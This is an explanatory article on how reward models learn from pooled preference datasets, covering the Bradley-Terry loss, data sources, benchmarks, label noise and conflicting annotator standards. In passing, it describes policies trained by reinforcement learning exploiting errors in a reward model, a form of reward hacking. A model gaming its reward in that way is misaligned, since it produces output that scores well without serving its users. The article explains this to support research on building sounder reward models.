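# Data quality and human annotation in training reward models from many sources

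## How a reward model learns from preference data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Developers train it on judgments of which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to choose among a language model's outputs or to train that model further. Training a language model to get higher scores is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT and Anthropic and Meta used for early versions of Claude and Llama.

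Developers usually pool several datasets of preference judgments that differ in their prompts, judges and standards for a good answer, and then train a single reward model on all of them. How well this works depends on what information the training procedure keeps from each judgment.

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two texts they prefer than to give a text an accurate absolute rating, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues explain in *RLHF Workflow* (2024). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent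 source. The user preferred the second answer, but the label records only that choice, not the reason for it. The preferred answer names a different man and is also longer and more cautious, so a model that sees only this pair could learn to reward any of those differences.

### From a comparison to a score

A reward model usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into one number. To link that number to the labels they need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It puts the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B, given prompt x, at

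P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between the two scores is the reward gap. If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 3.1 and the Zuma answer 1.1, the gap is 2. σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a judge will choose the Ramaphosa answer 88% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

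Training adjusts the model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

With a gap of 2 in favour of the chosen response, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator had chosen the Zuma answer instead, the same two scores would give a gap of −2 and a loss of 2.13. How strongly a pair moves the scores equals one minus the probability the model assigned to the recorded choice, which is 0.12 when the annotator agrees with the model and 0.88 when they disagree. In this example, a disagreement therefore has about seven times the effect on the scores, whether the model or the label is wrong.

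The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. A score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself, and nothing in the training ties a score on one prompt to a score on another. The loss also ignores how strongly the judge preferred one response. Even when annotators have recorded the strength of a preference, most developers keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook that shares its title with the survey, reports that Meta added a margin for strength of preference to the loss for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3 because the team saw the benefit diminish after scaling up.

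Developers use the reward model's scores in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, they sample N responses to a prompt from a language model, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the language model (here called the policy) generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over thousands of batches, this can push the policy toward text that exploits errors in the reward model. To limit this, developers subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy made before training began, but it does not correct the reward model's errors.

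### Where the pairs come from

Here, a source is a dataset with its own prompts, response generators, judges and labelling rules. Five examples cover the main ways to produce a label.

Paid annotators are the most obvious judges. For *HelpSteer* (2023), Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia hired about 200 people in the United States through the labelling firm Scale AI. An in-house model wrote four responses to each of roughly 10,000 prompts, and the annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated responses separately instead of comparing them because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, while the number of ratings grows linearly. Anyone who wants preference pairs must then derive them by pairing responses to the same prompt that have different ratings.

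Forum votes cost nothing to collect. Each example in the Stanford dataset SHP contains a question from one of 18 Reddit forums and two of the comments under it. The comment that more users liked is the chosen response. Dong and colleagues kept only pairs in which one comment's score was more than twice the other's, with at most five pairs per question. In the remaining pairs, the winning comments average 174 tokens (word fragments) and the losing ones 89, so a reward model could do well on this source largely by favouring longer responses.

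An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide which response is better. In UltraFeedback, four language models answered each of about 64,000 prompts, and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, assessed the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

Another reward model can also supply the labels. In the Magpie datasets, a Llama model writes the prompts and responses, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, scores five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Such labels can reproduce the scorer's biases. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, noticed that ArmoRM often scored text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model higher than text from 70-billion-parameter models. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted small amounts from the scores by hand until the larger models'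 text scored higher.

The same team used a rule to build preference pairs from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset that labels each prompt as harmful or benign and each response as a refusal or compliance. The chosen response is the refusal if the prompt is harmful (how to make a bomb) and the compliant answer if it is benign (how to make a cake). Writing quality doesn't affect the choice, so even a curt refusal of a harmful request is preferred to any compliant answer.

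In HelpSteer, Magpie and WildGuardMix, a person or a model assessed each response separately, and a script later formed the pairs. No judge chose between the two responses in a pair, but the Bradley-Terry loss treats these pairs the same as pairs in which a person chose directly.

### What one mixture contains

Developers combine sources because no single one covers everything they want the reward model to judge. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two public collections and found that one was better for safety and staying on topic, while the other was better for factual accuracy. For every base model they tried, training on both collections gave better average results across subjects than training on either alone.

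A set of preference pairs combined from several sources is a preference mixture. One that researchers have used widely grew out of the data collection by Dong and colleagues and goes by the name Preference 700K. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, list its eight sources:

| Source | Pairs | Who wrote the responses | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | Language models | GPT-4 |
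| UltraInteract | 161,927 | Language models | GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness part) | 115,396 | Language model | People |
| SHP | 93,301 | Reddit users | Reddit users |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | Language model | Paid annotators |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | Language models | People |
| Capybara | 14,811 | Language models | GPT-4 |
| Orca | 6,926 | Language models | GPT-4 |

HH-RLHF contains people's choices between two replies from an early Claude model. UltraInteract pairs correct with incorrect reasoning on complex problems. PKU-SafeRLHF contains separate judgments of helpfulness and safety, which its developers merged. Capybara contains multi-turn conversations, and Orca applies the same method to a different set of prompts.

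The table's rows add up to about 796,000 pairs. The mixture is smaller because its makers deleted pairs with similar scores, reasoning that near-ties are more likely to be mislabeled. Based on these counts, GPT-4 judged about two thirds of the pairs and language models wrote the responses in nearly nine tenths of them, so "human feedback" describes the dataset only loosely.

The number of pairs in a mixture also overstates its variety. UltraFeedback supplies more than 40% of the pairs from under 64,000 prompts, or over five pairs per prompt, whereas HH-RLHF has about one. Pairs that share a prompt are highly correlated. According to Lambert, the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT found that shuffling such pairs into the data made the reward model overfit, so the team grouped pairs by prompt and gave each prompt equal weight. If every pair counts equally, the source with the most pairs gets the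 most weight, even if those pairs come from relatively few prompts.

### How developers test a reward model

The basic measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a model that scores the chosen response slightly higher in every pair has the same accuracy as one that scores it much higher.

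The first widely used benchmark for reward models was *RewardBench* (2024). It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Many of the pairs come from existing chat evaluations, with labels checked by hand. Others include adversarial examples, correct and buggy versions of the same code, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that Dong and colleagues trained on their full collection of ten datasets scored only 65.1% on Chat Hard but 99.4% on Chat, which left little room to measure further improvement in that category.

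RewardBench 2 lowers the chance of guessing correctly to 25% on most of its 1,865 prompts by making the reward model pick the one correct response out of four. To keep leaked test material from inflating the scores, Malik and colleagues drew about 70% of the prompts from unpublished conversations between users and chatbots and checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

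The standard for a correct answer varies across the benchmark's six domains. In factuality, two LLM judges must agree that a response is accurate. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checks compliance. In mathematics, majority voting supplied the candidate answers, and the team then verified every item by hand, as it did for safety. In Focus, the wrong answers come from a model that received a subtly altered prompt, and the team checked the method but not every item. Ties has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model must rank every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The final score weights the six domains equally, so the 102 items in Ties count for as much as the 495 in Focus.

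Other benchmarks measure whether a reward model agrees with people. Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark presented in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), measures agreement with human preferences in one part and accuracy on questions with correct answers in another. Malik and colleagues chose accuracy because preferences are subjective, in their view. That is a fair reason for mathematics, but for tone or style there may be no correct answer to score against, which leaves human choices as the only evidence available.

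A reward model's benchmark score is decent evidence of how well it will work for best-of-N selection, but much weaker evidence of how well it will work as a training signal. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring between about 50 and 68 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they had started from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with poorer results after RLHF.

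### Trained reward models in 2026

Reward models no longer supply all of the feedback in reinforcement learning. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use the result as the reward. In a November 2026 textbook, Lambert describes preference training as one component alongside this method, used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

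LLM judges are an alternative to trained reward models in those remaining cases. Lambert finds that they tend to score lower than trained reward models on the benchmarks. In the 2025 results for RewardBench 2, a trained model with 8 billion parameters led with 84.1%, against 79.5% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. Gemini was well ahead in mathematics, though (89.8% to 77.6%). Stronger judges have appeared since. Some developers also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for the task. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests such judges on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. In the RewardBench 2 tests, the judge picks the best of four shuffled responses. The study leaves out the Ties subset, which does not fit that format.

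A trained scorer still takes less computation when there are many responses to rank. Dong and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model to rank responses during training, partly because scoring n responses takes only n evaluations. They did so even though they had also built a model that reads two responses together and predicts the winner, which scored 94.7% on reasoning, compared with 86.4% for the Bradley-Terry model.

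## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Annotators misread responses, and LLM judges overlook factual errors, so some labels in any preference dataset are wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss treats them the same as correct ones. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and, even more, on whether the errors are random.

### Random flips shrink the reward gap

Take a pair in which a careful judge would prefer response A with probability p, and suppose that errors reverse a share e of all labels at random. That share is the flip rate. The recorded label favours A in two cases. Either the judge preferred A and no error occurred, which has probability p(1 − e), or the judge preferred B and an error reversed the label, which has probability (1 − p)e. Adding the two gives

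observed probability = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If the true reward gap between responses A and B is 2, the probability that A is preferred is 0.88. With 20% of labels flipped, the observed probability falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or 0.73. In the Bradley-Terry model, that probability corresponds to a gap of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so the reward model learns half the true gap. Training settles there because the labels' upward and downward effects on the gap cancel. Among 100 such pairs, the 73 labels favouring A each push the gap up with a strength of 0.27, while the 27 favouring B each push it down with a strength of 0.73.

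The same calculation for other values shows the gap that a reward model learns if it fits the labels exactly:

| True gap | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Large gaps shrink the most. At 20% flips, the labels never imply a gap above 1.39, however much better one response is, because the better response wins at most 80% of the time. The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with one another. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 4, but the noisy labels imply gaps of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. No three scores can produce all three of those gaps, so the model can't fit the labels exactly even with unlimited data.

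As long as e is below one half, though, the observed probability stays on the same side of 50% as p, so the order of the responses doesn't change. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, since it is used to identify the better response. That is true for best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap between scores matters too, because the KL penalty doesn't shrink along with the scores. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the policy changes less than the developer intended.

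A developer can't determine the flip rate from the labels alone. If 73% of labels favour A, the true reward gap could be 2 with 20% flips, or 1 with no flips. In the second case, the minority votes are honest judgments. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model this way, assuming that each annotator always picks the response they personally rate higher and that personal biases vary between annotators. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that error rates generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, so their method requires a small set of verified labels.

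### Errors that depend on the pair

Real mistakes are more common on some pairs than on others. *CleanRM* contrasts two cases. In one, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one of the responses changes the time to 2 PM, an error that few annotators would miss. In the other, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. Both are reasonable, so annotators split. (Counting the minority's labels as errors assumes that the pair has a right answer, which is debatable.)

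When the probability of error varies with the prompt and the responses, the noise is instance-dependent. The formula still holds for each kind of pair, with its own value of e. Subtracting one half from both sides makes the consequence easier to see:

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

When the error rate e exceeds one half, the factor 1 − 2e is negative and the model learns the reverse of the true order. With a true gap of 2 and a 60% error rate, the better response is preferred in 42% of labels and the learned gap is −0.31. Collecting more labels with the same error rate makes the model more likely to learn the reversed order.

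An average flip rate doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in certain pairs. Suppose that four fifths of the pairs have 10% errors and one fifth have 60%. The average is 20%, the same as if a fifth of all labels were flipped at random, but a model that fits these labels ranks a fifth of the pairs backwards. This happens only if those pairs share something the model can detect, such as response length. If annotators reliably favour the longer response, most labels are wrong for pairs where the shorter response is better.

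*CleanRM*, which uses labels on single responses, such as a thumbs up, also separates the probability that a good response is labeled bad from the probability that a bad response is labeled good. The order reverses when the two probabilities add up to more than 1. If they are equal, this is the same condition as e greater than one half.

### Why a perfect model scores below 100%

Developers often test a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source, so the test labels contain errors as well. If a fraction e of those labels are wrong, a perfect model disagrees with all of them and its measured accuracy is 1 − e, or 80% when 20% of the labels are flipped.

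If a fraction e of the labels are flipped, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of e + (1 − 2e)a. With 20% of labels flipped, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74% and one that is right 70% of the time scores 62%, so a true difference of 20 points is measured as 12.

This assumes that label errors are unrelated to the model's errors. Otherwise, the better model can score lower. In the uneven example above, a perfect model agrees with 90% of the labels on four fifths of the pairs and 40% on the rest, for a total of 80%. A model that has learned the reversed order on the last fifth agrees with 60% of the labels there and scores 84%. The model that copied the annotators' mistakes then has the higher held-out accuracy, and only a gold set, with labels that people have verified under a strict procedure, would reveal the problem.

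### Memorising wrong labels

The derivation assumed many similar pairs, so that correct labels could outweigh wrong ones. But Sun and colleagues note that each response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison. A model with billions of parameters can fit a single wrong label by relying on details unique to the labeled text.

As training goes on, the loss pushes the reward model increasingly towards fitting the wrong labels. Suppose the model has learned to score the better response 4 points higher in each of 100 pairs, 20 of which are mislabelled. Each correctly labelled pair now pushes on the scores with a strength of 0.018, or 1.4 for all 80. Each mislabelled pair pushes with a strength of 0.98, or nearly 20 in total, so further training mostly fits the errors.

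Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this argument in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. The expected loss on an example is a weighted average of the loss on the right label and the loss on wrong ones, with the error probability as the weight on the wrong ones. They conclude that a reward model inevitably overfits wherever that probability is high. The equation alone doesn't establish this, because memorisation also depends on the model's capacity and the length of training.

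Experiments with fairly short training have found little memorisation. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters for five passes over HelpSteer2, with some labels replaced by random ones. The more labels were random, the worse the model did on both the training data and clean validation data. A model that was memorising would have kept doing well on the training data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models for a single pass with up to half the labels flipped. Confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none, but confident wrong ones did not become more common.

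### Sorting pairs by preference strength

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made an influential early attempt to find the wrong labels in a real dataset. They trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, shuffling the order each time, and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair. They called this average the preference strength.

About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on those labels. In one such pair, with a strength of −5.86, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one" and the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice. A pair whose responses were near-identical questions about the user's running plans had a strength of 0.003, and a pair in which the chosen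 response refuses to reveal a singer's home address had a strength of 9.16.

As a check, the team had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, then sorted the pairs by strength and compared its labels with the originals in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest.

They then divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each group alone. The two weakest groups produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set, and the next two produced models with about 50% accuracy. The model learned something useful from each of the other six, although the strongest group did not give the best results. Training loss on that group fell quickly while validation loss rose, which suggests that the model was learning simple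 patterns that didn't generalise. When they reversed the labels in the two weakest groups and trained on them again, accuracy improved. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), the conference version of this work, reports a similar pattern in a dataset of summaries.

About 40% of HH-RLHF was useless or harmful for training when used alone. The team calls the weakest fifth "incorrect", but the training results can't establish that. They selected those pairs because the labels contradicted what the models had learned from the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them was likely to do badly on validation pairs from the same dataset. A minority of annotators with a different but consistent standard would produce the same result. GPT-4's low agreement with the labels is better evidence of mistakes, though the 16.4% figure covers only the 500 most extreme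 validation pairs and GPT-4 has its own biases.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can also flip a known share of labels and measure what changes. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this with four datasets and four base models in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. One dataset, LMSYS, contains votes by visitors to a website for comparing chatbots. The table shows how much of its peak test accuracy each model kept with 30% of labels flipped.

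| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues describe all four datasets as "extremely noise invariant". The percentages of accuracy retained overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 90% of it falls to 63%, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps only 78.9%, the lowest figure in the table, it falls to 55% and loses three quarters of that advantage.

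Accuracy held up because, as the derivation predicts, the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as more labels were flipped but didn't cross it on most pairs. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels even cut the calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.183 to 0.086. Predictions on HH-RLHF and LMSYS collapsed toward 50% sooner than on the other datasets, which the team takes as a hint that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with.

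The study also compared datasets by size and information content. Larger models gained less from each doubling of the data, and more data sometimes lowered RewardBench scores. Training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF produced a higher score than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The team assessed information content by comparing numerical representations of the meaning of the two responses in each pair. HH-RLHF has many more pairs with nearly identical responses than UltraFeedback. Training only on pairs with dissimilar responses often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

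Two experiments from 2026 show effects of wrong labels that accuracy misses. Wu flipped the labels on between 10% and 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, but its average reward gap had already halved at 16%. Gemma's gap halved at 33%, although the formula predicts that even the smallest gaps should halve by 25%. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise. The 33% figure is also rough, because Wu did only three training runs per condition and tested nothing between 30% and 50%.

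Accuracy fell only slightly, but many rankings changed. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa reversed the ranking given by the model trained without flips on 11% of test pairs, and almost as many pairs became right as became wrong. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between training runs. The correlation between length and score also rose, from 0.16 without flips to 0.29 at 30% flips. At 50% flips, the labels contain no information about quality, yet scores still tended to rise with length.

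*Beyond Binary Preferences* uses labels on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. When the researchers replaced 25% of the labels with random values, the RewardBench average fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. It was 75.7% with 50% replaced and 53.2% with 100% replaced. A random value reverses the direction of a preference three times in seven, so 25% replacement amounts to about 11% flips. The 3.9-point drop at 25% is four times what Wu measured at a similar flip rate, perhaps partly because HH-RLHF's noisy test labels shrink every measured difference. Shifting every label by one step on the scale did no measurable harm. With half the labels replaced, the safety score fell by 2 points and the Chat Hard score by 9.

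Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps removed most of the signal. DeBERTa then disagreed with the unflipped model on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after reversing the 30% with the widest gaps and 20% after random flips. Wu argues that this is because pairs with narrow gaps supply most of the learning signal. That can't be the full explanation, since the loss pushes the model even harder on a flipped pair with a wide gap.

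The result also seems to conflict with the improvement that Wang and colleagues got from flipping the labels of weak pairs. But their weakest fifth had negative average reward gaps, whereas Wu was looking for close calls, many of which may already have had the right label. The outcome of flipping labels on pairs with small reward gaps is likely to depend heavily on the cutoff.

### From the reward model to the policy

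A reward model's accuracy on recorded pairs isn't enough to predict how well a policy trained with it will turn out. Liu, Shi and Sun say in their survey that the model also has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation leads the policy into, which the training pairs may not cover.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy it produces. They trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For every substitute, they measured how much of the possible gain in the true score a policy achieved. The substitute's accuracy predicted this fairly well for best-of-N, with a rank correlation of 0.75, and less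 well for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with 0.61. Substitutes of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. For PPO, the most informative test pairs compared a top-ranked response with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy toward the top of the range. Label errors among good responses may therefore do more harm than errors among poor ones.

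The damage to a policy accelerates as the flip rate rises. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's labels as correct, added noise to them and trained a small language model on the result. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models. Below 30% noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the original model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

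They also found that the kind of noise made no significant difference. One kind was purely random, and the other two put more errors on close pairs. The formula predicts the apparent conflict with Wu. The order is preserved here because the probability of an error on any given pair stayed below one half in all three kinds, but it is not preserved in Wu, who reversed every label in the targeted group. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that the accuracy of DPO models fell sharply as the share of flipped labels rose, when the flips depended on features of the pair such as length.

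For best-of-N, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select among them, and scored the selected responses with the model trained on unflipped labels. Selection with unflipped labels raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped and was about zero when 50% were. Every reward model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. Because the scoring model was trained on HH-RLHF's original labels, the test couldn't detect harm from errors already in those labels.

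There is less direct evidence from reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that 15% label noise in the reward model's training data lowered the policy's true reward, as measured by a separate gold reward model, under every algorithm tested. In their optimal-transport paper, Pan and colleagues deliberately flipped some labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, then trained reward models on it with either an ordinary loss or one that leaves out suspicious examples. Policies trained with the reward models that left out suspicious examples scored between 1 and 5 percentage points higher on three tests of resistance to harmful requests. The policies were trained for only 20 steps, and longer training would give them more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model.

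Noise in the reward itself is a different problem from wrong training labels. In *VIMPO* (2026), a program checked the answers of policies trained on mathematics, and both training methods compared did worse when 25% of those rewards were flipped. These errors are random each time and partly average out, whereas a reward model that has learned a wrong rule makes the same error every time, which a policy can learn to exploit.

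### How many labels are wrong

Estimates of the flip rate in real datasets vary enormously. The optimal-transport paper has the widest set of recent figures:

| Dataset | Who or what judged | Examples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
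| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues produced these with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that uses a classifier to find implausible labels. It trains the classifier on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and repeats this until every example has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. It flags an example if the predicted probability of a different label is at least as high as that label's average predicted probability among the examples that carry it.

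A flag therefore means that the label was hard to predict, not necessarily that it was wrong. The figure of 321,600 for HH-RLHF is exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so the classifier evidently judged responses one at a time. But whether a response is "chosen" depends on the other response in the pair. A mediocre answer is correctly labeled "chosen" next to a bad answer and "rejected" next to a good one. A classifier that sees only one response can do little better than guess in such cases, and guessing would conflict with about half the labels, which is close to the figure for SHP. For the three datasets with low estimates, Pan and colleagues used ratings of individual responses as the labels. This difference in labels could explain much of the contrast in the table.

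Reward models agree with the labels in both datasets more often than they should if the flagged labels were random errors. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, a perfect reward model would agree with only 52% of them, but Gao and colleagues' table of published results includes one that agreed with 74%. A flip rate of 39% would limit accuracy on HH-RLHF to 61%, but Wu's small DeBERTa model exceeded 65%. Either many of the flagged labels are right, or the errors follow patterns that reward models learn.

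Other estimates for HH-RLHF are lower. Wu puts the existing noise at 10% to 15%, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. That looks too low, because if both groups made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean an error rate of about 25% for each. This matches the share of pairs with negative preference strength. An error rate near 25% seems most plausible, but nobody has measured it against a large gold set.

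The low estimates, conversely, may be too low, because a classifier learns consistent errors along with everything else and then rates them as plausible. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

Differences in flip rates between sources affect a preference mixture even when the exact rates are unknown. Suppose 4% of HelpSteer's labels and 25% of HH-RLHF's are flipped. A true reward gap of 2 then appears as 1.74 in HelpSteer's labels and 0.80 in HH-RLHF's. A reward model trained on both learns a gap less than half as large on the kinds of prompts that come mainly from HH-RLHF, although the real differences in quality are the same.

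## Combining sources that apply different standards

Sources can conflict even when every label is correct. Annotators told to reward thorough answers choose differently from annotators told to reward brief ones, and both groups are right by their own standard. The Bradley-Terry loss can't represent this difference in standards because it has no term for who chose or by what criterion.

Suppose that two sources both contain many pairs of one detailed and one brief answer. Judges in source A prefer the detailed answer 80% of the time, and judges in source B prefer it 30% of the time. If A supplies 60% of the pairs, the share of labels favouring detail is

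0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

A reward model that fits these labels learns a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of detail. From A alone it would learn a gap of 1.4, and from B alone a gap of −0.8. If A supplies only 40% of the pairs, the share is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50,

and the model learns no preference at all. With any less of A, it would learn to prefer brevity. The judges are the same in every case, so the mixing ratio alone sets the result. That ratio is often an accident of dataset size, or of a filter that removes more pairs from one source than from the other.

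Pooling also lowers accuracy. In the 60/40 mixture, a model that always ranks the detailed answer higher matches 60% of the labels. A model given the source of each pair could rank the detailed answer higher for A and the brief one higher for B, which would match 80% of A's labels and 70% of B's, or 76% overall. More data of the same kind doesn't close this 16-point gap, and neither does estimating each source's reliability, since both are reliable.

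With three or more kinds of response, pooling can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats Y in 60% of comparisons. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives Y the highest score, because Y always beats Z while X loses to Z 40% of the time. The fitted scores imply that Y beats X in 58% of comparisons, when the true figure is 40%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, cite an earlier proof that averaging over judges' hidden differences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Without Z in the data, X would score higher than Y, so the ranking depends partly on which responses a source includes.

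All of this assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the sources. If source A contains only medical questions and source B only travel questions, the model can learn to favour detail in medicine and brevity in travel. That is good if the topics call for different answers, but bad if the two groups of annotators simply had different instructions.

### Conflicts between real datasets

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictory preferences in seven widely used datasets. To find recurring differences between paired responses, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks numerical representations of text into interpretable features. For selected features, an LLM judge marked which response in each pair showed the feature more, using 10,000 pairs per dataset. They then used a regression to estimate how much each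 feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

Several features of responses had opposite effects on people's preferences in different datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters liked an informal tone, while the strongest effect in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics such as abortion and religion, was a dislike of it. The contrast was sharpest on safety. Complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF, whereas refusing a request lowered it by 31 points on LMArena, where voters often chose toxic content over the refusal. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing such datasets may give a model contradictory signals.

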